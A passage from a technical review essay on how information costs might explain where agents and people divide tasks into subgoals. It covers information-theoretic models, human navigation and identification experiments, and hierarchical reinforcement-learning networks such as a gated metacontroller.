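The same method can produce something close to a lasting routine. Van Dijk gave an agent two equally good six-step routes to a goal. On one, the agent has to switch between two actions at every step, and on the other, after every second step. At each step, the agent picks an action and a memory state, which it can consult at the next step.

If the agent considers only the current step, it never uses its memory, since storing something takes information now and helps only later. With look-ahead information, it does use its memory. Having two memory states reduces the information it needs from 0.875 to 0.7 bits per step, and it then takes the alternating route 78% of the time. Each memory state stands for the next action, so the agent can choose what to do without looking at the world. It still has to look to choose what to remember, because the two states don't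 always follow each other in the same order.

With four memory states, the requirement falls to 0.23 bits. On the second route, the agent now cycles through all four states in a fixed order, and each state in effect specifies the next two actions, such as "the first action twice" or "the first action, then the second". The agent formed these short action sequences, which run with little input, without being given them or rewarded for using them.

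But the agent in this model is penalised only for the information it takes from the world, given what it remembers, and not for using its memory. Van Dijk acknowledges this and leaves open what a suitable penalty for memory would be, since keeping a memory fixed may differ from constantly changing it.

The penalty matters because of an identity much like the one for layers. Let M be the memory state the agent consults and J its combined choice of an action and a new memory state. Then

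I(M;J) + I(W;J|M) = I(W;J) + I(M;J|W) ≥ I(W;A)

The left side is the information the agent takes from its memory plus the information it takes from the world. It can't be less than I(W;A), the information an agent without memory would use if it took each action as often in each state as this agent does. If a bit from memory were penalized as much as a bit from the senses, memory could not reduce the agent's total penalty. The fall from 0.875 to 0.23 bits is therefore a shift from one source of information to another, and it benefits the agent only if bits from memory are penalized less than bits from the senses.

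That may often be true. A person who remembers which aisle they are working in doesn't have to check the order again. But Niven and colleagues measured the energy flies use to see, not to remember, so we can't tell from their results how far a real animal should rely on memory instead of looking again. The "free lunch" and the 0.064 bits per step have a similar limitation, because both assume that memory uses no resources. The warehouse worker saves 1 bit per pair by remembering the aisle, but there would be no saving if keeping and recalling that bit took as many resources as finding it again.

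### What commitment can cost in reward

In van Dijk's examples, the agent saves information while still earning the highest possible reward. This is easier in a world where nothing unexpected happens. If an agent follows a routine without checking whether it is still the best choice, an unexpected event can leave it doing the wrong thing.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured this loss for agents that choose among subtasks. A committed agent finishes each subtask before choosing again, while the alternative agent has the same subtasks but can switch at any step. Liu and Jing point out that commitment affects reward both by preventing the agent from switching when another subtask becomes better and by influencing which subtasks it learns to choose.

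They separate the two effects in a small grid world where each step has a reward of −1, so that a return of −8 means an average of eight steps. They worked out the best way of choosing subtasks for a committed agent and for one that reconsiders, and then tried each with and without commitment:

| How the agent learned to choose | Finishes each subtask | Reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| For use with commitment | −12 | −11 |
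| For use without commitment | −14 | −8 |

Letting the committed agent reconsider saves one step, and choosing subtasks with reconsideration in mind saves three more. The agent does worst when it learns to choose without commitment and then has to commit, because an agent that expects to be able to switch can start a subtask that would be a poor choice if it had to finish it.

Liu and Jing prove that, with two levels, committing never yields more reward than reconsidering when each is done optimally. With more levels, this holds only under a further condition, because a lower level may have a different reward, and interrupting it from above can make the overall result worse.

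They also tested learned options in a version of Four Rooms where moves can go wrong. With eight options and a one-in-three chance that a move leads to a random neighbouring cell, committed agents took 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal. The same agents took 23.4 steps when they could reconsider, and agents whose learning had accounted for reconsidering took 16.8. In another version, where accidents could move the agent to any free cell, the gain from learning to reconsider grew as accidents became more common, from 18.6 to 48.5 steps with four options and from 23.4 to 36.9 with eight. The results for smaller slips were less regular.

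Committing to a subtask was still useful during learning. In both settings that Liu and Jing highlight, agents that reconsidered at every step from the start of training did worse, because following a subtask for a while takes an agent to places it would rarely reach by choosing again at every step. Liu and Jing often got their best results from agents that committed to subtasks while exploring but learned how to act without committing.

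None of these comparisons includes a penalty for information, and adding one could change the ranking. Suppose an agent that reconsiders reaches its goal in 8 steps and uses 1.5 bits per step, or 12 bits in total. A committed agent takes 12 steps but uses only 0.5 bits per step, or 6 in total. If each step has a reward of −1, commitment saves 6 bits but loses 4 units of reward, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty per bit exceeds two thirds of a unit. With a smaller penalty, the agent should keep reconsidering, even though committing would save information.

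An agent might try to avoid this choice by following a routine and reconsidering only after an accident, but it would have to check at each step whether one had happened. Checking takes about 0.08 bits per step if one move in a hundred goes wrong at random, but 0.92 bits if one in three does, which may be as much as the routine saves.

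## Do people divide tasks as information costs predict?

Psychologists have proposed several costs that could explain where people divide a task into parts. Two of these are the cost of using information about the goal and the effort of working out what to do beforehand. A person can face one without the other. Someone who has driven to the same office for ten years no longer has to plan the route, but if they sometimes drive to the gym instead, they still have to use goal information at the junction where the routes split. A stranger with only one possible destination has to plan a route but has no goal information to use. In most experiments both costs lead to the same subgoals, so a result that supports one usually supports the other too.

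### What each account counts

Van Dijk and colleagues measure how much information about the goal an agent uses to choose each action, given the situation, I(G;A|W), and place subgoals where the agent needs new goal information. Genewein and colleagues measure how much information about the situation the agent uses to choose its actions, I(W;A). Their model mainly predicts how coarse a person's responses should be, rather than where subgoals should lie.

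Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, count the bits needed to write down the best behaviour for a whole set of tasks. An agent has a separate policy for each task, but it can also have routines that several tasks share. The length of the description is

bits = Σ [r log₂(d + m) + c log₂ d]

where the sum runs over every step of every task. Here d is the number of moves available at that step and m is the number of routines that could start there. The value of r is 1 if the step requires a new entry in the task's own policy, and c is 1 if it requires a new entry in a routine. Otherwise they are 0. A routine lengthens the list of choices wherever it is available, but its own entries count only once, however many tasks use it. The best hierarchy is the one with the shortest description.

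Solway and colleagues prove that this hierarchy also minimises the number of attempts (as a geometric mean) that an agent needs to find the right behaviour by trial and error, so a shorter description means a shorter search for this kind of learner. The wrong routines can slow learning. In a simulated world of four rooms, an agent with routines for reaching the doorways learned much faster than one with no routines, but an agent with routines for reaching certain corners learned much more slowly than the one with none.

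McNamee, Wolpert and Lengyel (2016), in *Efficient state-space modularization for planning*, describe the planning instead of the finished behaviour. Their planner searches at random, and a route that it would find with probability p has a description length of −log p. Dividing the world into modules lets the planner first find a sequence of modules and then fill in the route inside each one. The best division minimises

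L(planning across modules) + Σ L(planning within each module)

A third kind of length is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. According to Archer and colleagues, Maisto and colleagues proposed in 2015 that people choose intermediate goals to minimise this length. For one subgoal z on the way from s to g, the idea comes to roughly

minimise K(s→z) + K(z→g)

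where K is the length of the shortest program for each part. No general method can calculate K exactly, so any test needs a particular programming language or an approximation. The same three researchers later developed the approach further. Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016), in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, used it to explain people's successes and mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between three pegs without ever placing a disk on a smaller one.

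Finally, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, count the time a planning algorithm takes. The cost of getting from s to g with a set of subgoals Z is

C(s,g) = min over z in Z or z = g of [steps(s→z) + search time(s→z) + C(z,g)]

and the best set of subgoals has the lowest average cost over all the trips a person might have to make. This cost contains no bits at all. It depends on the algorithm, and Correa and colleagues tried several. A breadth-first search looks at all places one step away, then all places two steps away, and so on. Iterative deepening follows one route at a time up to a limit, and starts again with a higher limit if it fails. It takes longer but has to remember only the current route. A random walk simply wanders until it arrives.

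### Two clusters and a bridge

A small example shows how closely these accounts can agree. Eight places form two clusters of four, with A, a1, a2 and a3 on the left and B, b1, b2 and b3 on the right. A path joins each pair of places within a cluster, and one more path, the bridge, joins A to B. A person may have to go from any place to any other, and always takes the shortest route.

On a trip from a1 to b1, the person passes through A and B. At a1 they need 1.15 bits of goal information on average, to choose between a2, a3 and A. At A they need no new information, because anyone who passes through A on the way from a1 must be going to the other cluster. At B they need another 1.58 bits to choose between b1, b2 and b3. So people need new goal information at B on trips to the right, and at A on trips to the left.

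The formula of Solway and colleagues leads to the same two places. Describing all 56 trips takes about 191 bits without routines and about 186 bits when each cluster has one routine for crossing the bridge. The left cluster's routine ends at B, and the right cluster's ends at A. The saving is small because the clusters are small, and if each cluster had only three places, the routines would lengthen the description from 74 to 83 bits.

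For a planner that searches at random, the trip from a1 to b1 has a description length of 44.5 bits. A border at the bridge reduces this to about 9.5 bits, because the planner can first decide to cross to the other cluster and then search only within each cluster. The best division may have other borders too. When McNamee and colleagues applied their method to two large rooms, it also split each room in half.

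An iterative-deepening search for the same trip tries up to 34 partial routes, counting repeats. Using A as a subgoal reduces this to 20, and using B reduces it to 17. On the way back the two numbers swap, so A and B are equally good overall. The shortest program depends on the programming language, but a language with an instruction for reaching the bridge would probably favour A and B too.

If a new place C is added in the middle of the bridge, with paths only to A and B, it is halfway along the four-step trip from a1 to b1. The search tries up to 58 partial routes with no subgoal, 38 with A, 36 with B and 23 with C. C is also the best single subgoal averaged over all trips, and it has the highest betweenness, with 16 pairs of places whose shortest path runs through it, compared with 15 each for A and B. But a person passing through C has nothing to decide, so they need no new goal information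 there, and the informational subgoals remain at A and B.

Solway's formula predicts something between these results. The description is equally long whichever cluster C belongs to, so the border can run on either side of C, and C shares the role of subgoal with A or B. In another demonstration, McNamee and colleagues found that a corridor became its own module.

The two accounts disagree about C only because a person there has nothing to decide. If C had paths to several places in each cluster, a person arriving there would need goal information to choose between them, so the account based on goal information would mark C too. The accounts would also disagree if every trip ended at b1. Nobody would need goal information, but a person who didn't know the way would still have to search for it.

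### Bus stops and bottlenecks

Solway and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people discover the hierarchies their formula favours. In the first, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations without ever seeing a map. On each trial, they saw one location and had to pick its three neighbours. The first 20 people practised this for 55 minutes and the rest for 40. Everyone then chose where to put a bus stop they could reach in one step from anywhere, to save steps on later deliveries.

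The town had two clusters of five locations joined by a bridge. Every location had exactly three neighbours, so the two at the bridge had no more connections than the rest. After adjusting for chance, people made one of these two their first choice for a bus stop 4.4 times as often as the other locations. This shows that people can find a bottleneck from purely local information. It is weaker evidence about subgoals, because a bus stop at the bridge also shortens trips, so someone who knew the layout and never divided a route into parts would still have had a good reason to put it there.

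The next two experiments came closer to planning, and used a town of 19 locations, only one of which was a bottleneck. In one, ten people made deliveries and sometimes had to mark either all the locations on a shortest route, in any order, or just one of them. They strongly tended to mark the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 people were asked whether they would pass through a given location on the way from one place to another. They were right 98% of the time, and answered faster when the location was the bottleneck, whether the correct answer was yes or no.

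Unlike the graph with C in the middle, this town had a bottleneck with two neighbours on the far side. A person who reached the bottleneck still had to choose between them, which takes up to 1 bit of goal information. So the result fits both kinds of cost.

The fourth experiment used a version of the Tower of Hanoi. The shortest description of this puzzle divides its positions into three regions, one for each peg that the largest disk can be on, so moving that disk crosses a border between regions. Some problems have two solutions of equal length, one that crosses a border once and one that does so twice. Of 35 people, 17 mostly chose the solution with one crossing and seven mostly chose the one with two. Solway and colleagues had predicted this preference by assuming that keeping subgoals in memory takes effort. Their formula for description length doesn't include that effort, so the result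 supports the division into regions only if one also accepts this assumption.

Solway and colleagues also observed what the goal-information account most clearly predicts, but called it a nuisance. In their four-room world, the best hierarchy sometimes treated a single location near the middle of a room as its own region. They noted that van Dijk and Polani had found subgoals in such places, where the lines between doorways cross. They attributed the effect to which of several equally short routes they had happened to include, and avoided it by selecting sets of routes that spread the traffic more evenly.

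That made sense if people choose between equally short routes at random. But if people limit how much goal information they use, they should favour shared routes, and the crossings would be a real effect. None of the four experiments tested which is true.

### Thirty graphs

Most accounts make similar predictions for graphs with an obvious bridge, so Correa and colleagues looked for graphs where the predictions differ. They calculated several models' predictions for all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states, and randomly chose 30 of the 1,676 that suited an online experiment. Of the 952 people who finished it, they kept the 806 who had learned to find reasonably short routes, leaving 21 to 30 per graph.

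Each person first made 30 trips between places that were not neighbours. The places appeared in random positions around a circle, so distances on the screen gave no help. During a trip, people could see only the connections from their current place, though they saw the full set between trips. Correa and colleagues worried that people would name the places they had visited most, so the researchers added short trips to other places, which evened out the visits.

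People then answered three kinds of question. Ten times they planned a trip and chose a place they would visit along the way, and ten times they said which place they would set as a subgoal, if any. At the end they chose one place for instant teleportation. The table shows how much better each model predicted the answers than random choice did, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic (higher is better).

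| Model | Place along the way | Subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Search cost, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Search cost, breadth-first | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Description length of behaviour | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Number of visits | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
| Search cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |

Search cost with iterative deepening did better than description length on all three questions. Betweenness did better still, although it isn't a theory of why people have subgoals. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut, because its predictions are close to those of iterative deepening and it takes far less computation. But calculating betweenness exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, which people are unlikely to do, so it is unclear how they use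 it, if they do.

The comparison with description length is less decisive than it appears. Solway's formula divides a graph into regions, but people answered the questions by choosing single places. Correa and colleagues therefore had to convert regions into places, and they chose to give equal weight to every place on a border between regions. When the bottleneck is a single place, this also gives weight to its neighbours, which people seldom chose. They acknowledge that there are many ways to do this conversion and no agreement on the right one. Part of the gap in the table may come from their choice.

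The poor result for the random walk isn't direct evidence against McNamee and colleagues' account, even though their planner also searches at random. In Correa's version, a random walker with a subgoal has to reach that exact place before going on, when it might have found the goal sooner without the subgoal. McNamee's planner searches within one module at a time, so dividing the task can shorten its search a lot.

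It is also uncertain how closely people's answers reflect what they do. On trips with several shortest routes, people took one through the place they later named as their subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes. The difference is reliable but small. People who more often named subgoals took somewhat shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29 with route length), but did not finish their trips any faster. The instructions told people that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of whether they would have used any without that suggestion.

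None of the models in the table measures goal information, so the experiment favours search cost over one kind of description length but doesn't show how either compares with van Dijk's account. The existing data could help make that comparison, since all the goals were known and one can calculate I(G;A|W) for each of the 30 graphs. The useful graphs would be those with a place like C, which many routes pass through but where there is little to decide.

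More recent studies have added new tasks without making that comparison. In *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025), people looked for an exit in maps made up of several fragments. A model that plans one fragment at a time predicted their moves significantly better than either an optimal planner or one that looks only a limited number of moves ahead. The test used only decisions where the models predicted different routes, so it shows that people depart from the best overall plan in a modular way. Planning by fragment both shortens the search and reduces how much people must keep in mind at once, so either benefit could explain the result. In *Learning to Decompose* (2025), neural networks developed subgoal preferences similar to people's as they learned to find their way through graphs.

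### Planning in a city

McNamee and colleagues tested their account against results already published by others. In one study, students at the University of Toronto imagined walking between places on their campus. They imagined each route much faster than they could have walked it, and the ratio of walking time to imagined time was higher for longer routes. McNamee and colleagues found that this ratio rises more slowly as routes get longer, fitting a logarithmic curve better than a straight line. In their model, the saving from planning with modules follows the same kind of curve.

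But McNamee and colleagues had no detailed map of the campus, so the model's curve comes from the streets of Soho in London. The curves also differ in scale. Modules shorten the description of a route in Soho by a factor of less than two, while the students' imagined walks were up to about 35 times as fast as real ones. McNamee and colleagues attribute this difference to imagined movement being faster anyway. That is reasonable, but it leaves only the shape of the curve as evidence, and many processes produce curves that level off.

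In a brain-imaging study, people found their way through a virtual Soho. Activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, followed changes in the number of streets connected to the current one, but only when people chose the route themselves. In the model, these changes correlate at 0.79 with changes in the amount of planning each module requires. This links hippocampal activity to planning only indirectly, because the study did not compare brain activity with the model's own predictions. The link also depends on people using the best possible modules and planning each one as they enter it.

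The same theory fits recordings from rats in a T-shaped maze. After long training, cells in the striatum, a region involved in habits, fired mainly at the start, around the turn and at the goal. In the model, the junction becomes a separate module, which would explain the activity there. But an agent that uses as little goal information as possible also needs that information at the junction, so this finding doesn't distinguish between the accounts either.

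A more basic objection is that description length, measured in bits, may not capture how hard planning is. In the reviews that NIPS published for *Efficient state-space modularization for planning* (2016), one reviewer asked why it should be a better measure than, say, average planning time. Another argued that it makes sense only if someone plans by flipping coins, or has to record or pass on the route. McNamee and colleagues do propose that the brain sends routes in a compressed form, and acknowledge that more realistic planners could lead to different modules. Until there is evidence for a particular planner, their bits are hard to compare with van Dijk's, which measure how much the goal affects each step and don't depend on how the agent found its policy.

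### Choosing how precise to be

The most direct test of Genewein and colleagues' predictions, which concern abstraction, comes from the same line of research. In *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019) showed people an ellipse hidden among moving dots for half a second. The ellipse was one of twelve, ranging from almost a straight line to almost a circle. People could answer with one of twelve small buttons, six medium ones or three large ones. A correct answer earned 1 point on a small button, 0.8 on a medium one and 0.6 on a large one, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

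The researchers made the task harder in two ways, by adding distracting dots and by allowing only 450 milliseconds to answer instead of 5 seconds. This gave six conditions of 600 trials each. Only eleven people took part, one of them the lead author, but each spent about seven hours on the task. All eleven did the conditions in the same order, from easy to hard, so practice would have worked against the expected decline in performance.

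As the task got harder, people's answers carried less information about the ellipse, and they used the larger buttons more. The model predicts exactly this change. Lindig-León and colleagues then compared people's scores with the highest score possible for the amount of information in their answers:

efficiency = (score − best score with no information) / (best score with the same information − best score with no information)

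Efficiency was about 70%. People earned 0.22 extra points for each extra bit of information, almost the same as the 0.21 the model predicts.

The payoffs make this last match likely. Telling the ellipses apart twice as finely takes one more bit and is worth 0.2 more points at every level. Even a person who never changed levels could come close to that rate. If they used only the small buttons and their mistakes were evenly spread, they would gain about 0.23 points per bit as their accuracy rose from 60% to 70%. The shift between levels is better evidence that people adapt their abstraction to what they can process.

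The missing 30% is evidence about what limits people. The basic model treats all wrong answers alike, but people mostly made near misses and identified the most extreme ellipses best. Models that assume people perceive roundness noisily reproduced both patterns and predicted people's responses better than the basic model. In these models, a person forms an uncertain impression of the ellipse and then picks the button with the highest expected score. Someone with a 50% chance of being right on a small button and a 75% chance on a medium one should press the medium one, because its expected score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the small one.

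So people may choose larger buttons because they aren't sure what they saw, even if there is no penalty for using information. Lindig-León and colleagues argue that the two descriptions are compatible. The ellipses were not ambiguous, since a simple computer program identified all of them, so the noise is itself a limit on how much a person can process. This is a fair argument, but if the noise is such a limit, the experiment can't show whether people save information that they could have used. It also can't show where levels of abstraction come from, because the experimenters supplied all three. Lindig-León and colleagues suggest leaving out these supplied levels in future work.

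### Running actions together

An agent that has to limit the information it uses also has a reason to combine actions into fixed sequences, as van Dijk's agent did when it could remember its last action. Lai, Huang and Gershman made this argument for people in *Action chunking as policy compression* (2022). Suppose a person has to press one of four keys depending on which of four pictures appears. If the pictures are equally common and come in random order, each press takes 2 bits of information. If the second picture always follows the first, the person can press the second key straight after the first, using no information from the second picture.

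In the experiments, people learned which key went with each picture, and some pictures always came in the same order. They came to perform those key presses as a unit, responding faster within the sequence. Speed alone doesn't show that they were using less information, because anyone who can foresee the next picture can get a finger ready and still check before pressing. Changing the usual order is a better test, because people who have stopped looking will press the old key, while those who are only well prepared will hesitate and correct themselves.

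This task involves no route planning, so search cost explains little about it. Action sequences are therefore well suited to testing for effects of information cost alone, although the information here is about the state, not the goal.

### Did anyone measure goal information in human movement?

Feit and Mettler (2017) used van Dijk and Polani's ideas directly in a study of human movement, *First-Person Perceptual Guidance Behavior Decomposition using Active Constraint Classification*. They cite relevant goal information as a way to find subgoals. In their experiment, people steered a simulated vehicle around obstacles as fast as they could while a device tracked their gaze.

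But they did not calculate it. They placed subgoals where a driver stopped turning and began to go straight, reasoning that the limits on the vehicle's movement change there. These points clustered where several paths came together, as expected if subgoals don't depend on the starting point. However, drivers who have to round the same corner would produce such a cluster no matter how much information they used.

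The measure couldn't have been tested on these data, because the drivers started from 20 different positions but all headed for the same corridor. With only one goal, I(G;A|W) is zero everywhere. One could treat each subgoal as a goal and measure how much it affects the steering, but that would assume the subgoals the analysis was meant to find. A proper test would need several destinations in the same surroundings, and enough trips to each to estimate how the destination changes what people do at every point.

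### Forgetting at doorways

Van Dijk linked forgetting at doorways to dropped goal information. The best-known evidence for this forgetting comes from Gabriel Radvansky and colleagues. In *Walking through doorways causes forgetting* (2006), Radvansky and Copeland had people carry objects between tables in a virtual building. People were worse at recognising the object they were carrying or had just put down after going through a doorway than after walking the same distance within one room. Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin found the same effect in real rooms in 2011. They also found that going back to the first room didn't restore the memory.

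The effect of doorways on forgetting has turned out to be less dependable than earlier work suggested. In *Doorways do not always cause forgetting*, McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments using virtual reality, video and real rooms, and found no significant effect overall. In the one experiment where people had to do a second task that occupied their working memory, doorways made them more likely to mistake a wrong object for one they had just seen.

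An effect that appears mainly when people are already holding a lot in memory would fit an account based on limited capacity. But the objects in these experiments don't correspond well to the goal information that Van Dijk's agent drops. The agent drops only what it no longer needs, such as which doorway to take. Someone who goes to the kitchen for scissors needs to remember the scissors even more after passing through the doorway, so the model predicts that they should remember the scissors and forget the route, whereas people often enter a room and forget why they came.

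Radvansky and colleagues propose a different explanation for the effect: people build a mental model of their situation and start a new one when they enter another room, which makes the contents of the old one harder to retrieve. If so, a doorway should affect memories of the previous room whether or not they are still useful, whereas if people are dropping goal information, it should affect only those that are no longer useful. One could test this in the office building with four doors and sixteen desks by stopping people just inside the room and asking for either the door number or the desk number. If people are dropping goal information, only the door number should be harder to recall than it was in the corridor.

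## Do trained neural networks form subgoals when information is restricted?

Researchers can penalise a neural network for processing information, vary the penalty, and look for subgoals in the network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. This makes the penalty's effects easier to isolate than in experiments with people, where researchers can't set it directly. But networks that could have learned lasting routines have often failed to keep them.

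### Routines that collapse

One well-known method, Option-Critic, learns options and their termination conditions together from reward alone. Its options often shrink to single steps, as Arumugam, Fan and Liu (2025) explain in *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series*. The method decides when to stop an option by calculating

A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s)

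where Q(s,o) is the reward the agent can expect if it continues option o in state s, and V(s) is what it can expect if it chooses again. Training makes stopping less likely when A is positive and more likely when A is negative. If the agent chooses well, A is never positive, because a new choice can always include the same option. So training can push the agent towards stopping but hardly ever towards continuing.

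Jean Harb and colleagues added a "deliberation cost" η to A, so that an option stops only if another is worth at least η more. (Arumugam and colleagues print this as A − η, which would encourage stopping, but the rule they describe requires A + η.) The penalty is the same for every switch, however much information the switch requires. Arumugam and colleagues instead train a second network to detect abrupt changes, such as spikes in prediction error, and end options when it detects one. They report faster learning and higher rewards in two test problems, but the subgoals depend on which changes the designers trained the network to detect.

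When a network learns skills, or options, by imitating recorded behaviour, it may fit the data equally well with one skill per step or one skill per recording. *Learning Options via Compression* (LOVE; Jiang et al., 2022) addresses these degenerate solutions by adding a penalty on the length of the recordings' description in terms of skills. Agents using the resulting skills solved new tasks with less practice than agents using skills trained only to fit the recordings.

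Suppose each recording has twelve steps and consists of three routines, each chosen from the same four. If there are four possible moves, naming every step takes up to 24 bits, while naming the three routines takes 6. Naming the whole recording also takes 6 bits, since there are 64 possible recordings, but it requires 64 skills instead of four. Penalizing the bits used to name skills therefore rules out single-step skills, but it doesn't rule out skills that span a whole recording unless the number of skills is also limited. Jiang and colleagues also required each skill to last at least three steps, so the penalty wasn't the only thing preventing single-step skills.

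Goyal and colleagues had already restricted goal information directly in InfoBot. One part of their network turns the state and goal into a code z, and another chooses an action from the state and the code. They trained the network to maximise

E[reward − β D(p(z|s,g)‖q(z))]

where q is a standard normal distribution. (Here a high β means that information is expensive, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier models.) The goal can affect the action only through the code, so on average the divergence is at least as large as I(A;G|S), and keeping it small also limits the goal information the agent uses.

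After this training, Goyal and colleagues fixed the first part of the network and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states, such as junctions, where the code depended strongly on the goal. The bonus, which shrank with repeated visits, helped the agent explore new mazes more effectively than bonuses for novelty or surprise did. Modhe and colleagues, whose agent was given no external goals, later reported comparable or better results in new environments. Neither project trained a network to determine when one routine should end and the next begin. *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (2024) describes a network that learned to mark changes of context, but its designers required parts of its internal state to change only rarely.

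### Subgoals in a network that predicts behaviour

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) trained networks only to predict what other agents would do, then looked for subgoals inside the networks (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*).

The agents had to visit coloured squares in a particular order. One version used a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours and four walls, placed at random each time. The colours formed four fixed pairs, and visiting both colours of a pair in order counted as one subgoal. In the other version, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to control eight joints to walk around a 4-by-4 grid with four colours and one wall. Each colour was a subgoal. Every training task in both versions had three subgoals.

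The networks learned from recordings that contained observations and actions but no rewards, goals or task names. Kobayashi and colleagues trained them to minimise

−Σ [log p(a_t|o₁…o_t) + λ log p(o_(t+1)|o₁…o_t)]

where a_t is the next action, o₁…o_t are the observations so far, and λ sets how much predicting the next observation counts. There is no penalty on information.

Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the current subgoal from the network's activations, were used to look for subgoals in the grid-world network. Their accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with 25% for guessing among four subgoals. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the first steps towards one colour may also be the first steps towards another. The probes became more confident as an agent's route provided more evidence of its subgoal.

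Even so, 50% is well below the accuracy that the recordings make possible. Once an agent has visited the first colour of a pair, the second colour is certain. If all the walks between colours were equally long, someone who knew the training tasks and remembered which colours the agent had visited could name its subgoal about 71% of the time.

The stronger evidence comes from changing the activations. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate matrix U for each subgoal and used it to adjust the activations e at one layer:

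e ← e + Ue

Each matrix makes the network act as if it were pursuing a particular subgoal. The researchers then switched the matrices on in the right order for a task the network had never seen. In the grid world, this task has six subgoals, and none of the five transitions between them occurs in the training tasks. The network solved such tasks with a high success rate without further training of its own connections. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network. Because the matrices relied on correct subgoal labels, this result shows that the network had a usable representation of subgoals, but not that it could tell when to switch between them.

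The representation still formed when the recorded agents sometimes moved at random, but some networks failed to develop it when predicting observations had very little weight in training. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this failure is specific to their environment, but predicting actions alone may not always be enough to form the representation.

### A controller with a gate

To find the subgoals without labels, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the trained network, so that its connections could no longer change, and added a second network called a metacontroller. During training it works in five steps:

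1. It reads the frozen network's activations for the whole recording, including the steps still to come, and summarises them.
2. At each moment, it uses the summary and the activations so far to produce the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and draws a candidate code of eight numbers from it.
3. A gate b, between 0 and 1, mixes the candidate z̃ with the previous code: z_t = b_t z̃_t + (1 − b_t) z_(t−1). At 0 the old code stays in force, and at 1 the candidate replaces it. The gate doesn't receive the summary of the future.
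4. The resulting code determines a matrix U, which adjusts the frozen network's activations as before.
5. The frozen network predicts the next action.

The metacontroller needs to see the whole recording because an agent's early steps often don't reveal where it is going. Kobayashi and colleagues trained it to minimise

Σ [−log p(a_t|o₁…o_t, z₁…z_t) + α D(N(μ_t,Σ_t)‖N(0,I))]

where μ_t and Σ_t are the mean and variance from the second step, and N(0,I) is a standard normal distribution. If the metacontroller draws every candidate from the standard distribution, the penalty is zero, but the code is only noise. The more the candidates depend on the recording, the higher the penalty. A high α therefore makes information expensive.

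This formula favours switching rarely, though it doesn't penalise switching directly. While the gate is closed, the candidate has no effect, so it can be pure noise and add nothing to the penalty. If a subgoal takes 2 bits to specify and lasts ten steps, sending it once and then closing the gate takes 2 bits, while sending it again at every step takes 20. As in van Dijk's models with memory, the penalty applies to fetching information but not to keeping it.

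After training, the gate stayed closed most of the time and opened when the agent's subgoal changed. Its openings matched these changes almost perfectly, even for the ant, whose observations and movements are continuous. The codes were less reliable. When Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a code for a particular colour partway through a walk, the ant reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. Inserting a code raised the success rate from 10% to 24% for a change of subgoal that never occurred in training. The codes were noisy because they came from randomly generated behaviour.

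### What the penalty does

Kobayashi and colleagues then varied α and plotted the unweighted penalty term (the rate) against the error in predicting actions (the distortion). The curve has a gap where a small increase in rate greatly reduces the error. The metacontrollers on the lower-error side of the gap are those that switch when the subgoal changes.

When the gap is large, the researchers don't have to set α precisely to find the subgoals. As a made-up example, suppose a metacontroller can send nothing and have an error of 10, send 6 bits about subgoals and have an error of 4, or send 16 bits that include minor details of the route and have an error of 3. It minimises the error plus α times the number of bits, so sending the 6 bits is best for any α between 0.1 and 1. If those 6 bits reduced the error only to 7, sending them would be best only for α between 0.4 and 0.5.

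The evidence for the gap is fairly narrow. Each network has its own curve, so Kobayashi and colleagues picked one network at random and trained ten metacontrollers on it for each value of α. They also judged by hand whether the switches matched the subgoals.

Training the base network and the metacontroller together made the matching switches disappear. For most values of α, the gate opened once at the beginning, and one code lasted for the whole recording. Both networks started untrained in the grid world, but in the ant world the base network started with its pretrained connections, so pretraining is not enough if the network can still change afterwards.

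The penalty does not discourage this collapse. The grid world has 16 training tasks, so naming a whole task takes 4 bits if the tasks are equally common. Naming the three subgoals one by one takes 2 bits for the first and 1 bit for each of the others, because only two subgoals can follow each one. The total is again 4 bits, by the same chain rule that applies to layered decisions. If each code has to mean the same thing wherever it occurs, naming three subgoals takes 6 bits, which is more than a single code for the whole task.

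When both networks can change, the base network can learn to carry out a whole task from one code. A frozen base network probably can't, because its existing representation responds to one subgoal at a time. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise conclude that pretraining builds a representation that fits the subgoals, and that the metacontroller can find the subgoals only if this representation stays fixed.

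The networks came to represent subgoals by learning to predict, without an explicit information penalty. The penalty helped divide behaviour into discrete pieces, but only when the base network already represented subgoals and was held fixed. The subgoals were also part of the tasks that the recorded agents performed, so the networks recovered structure that was already in those agents' behaviour. Van Dijk's agent, by contrast, has subgoals because of how it limits its use of information about its own goal.

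### Learning longer tasks

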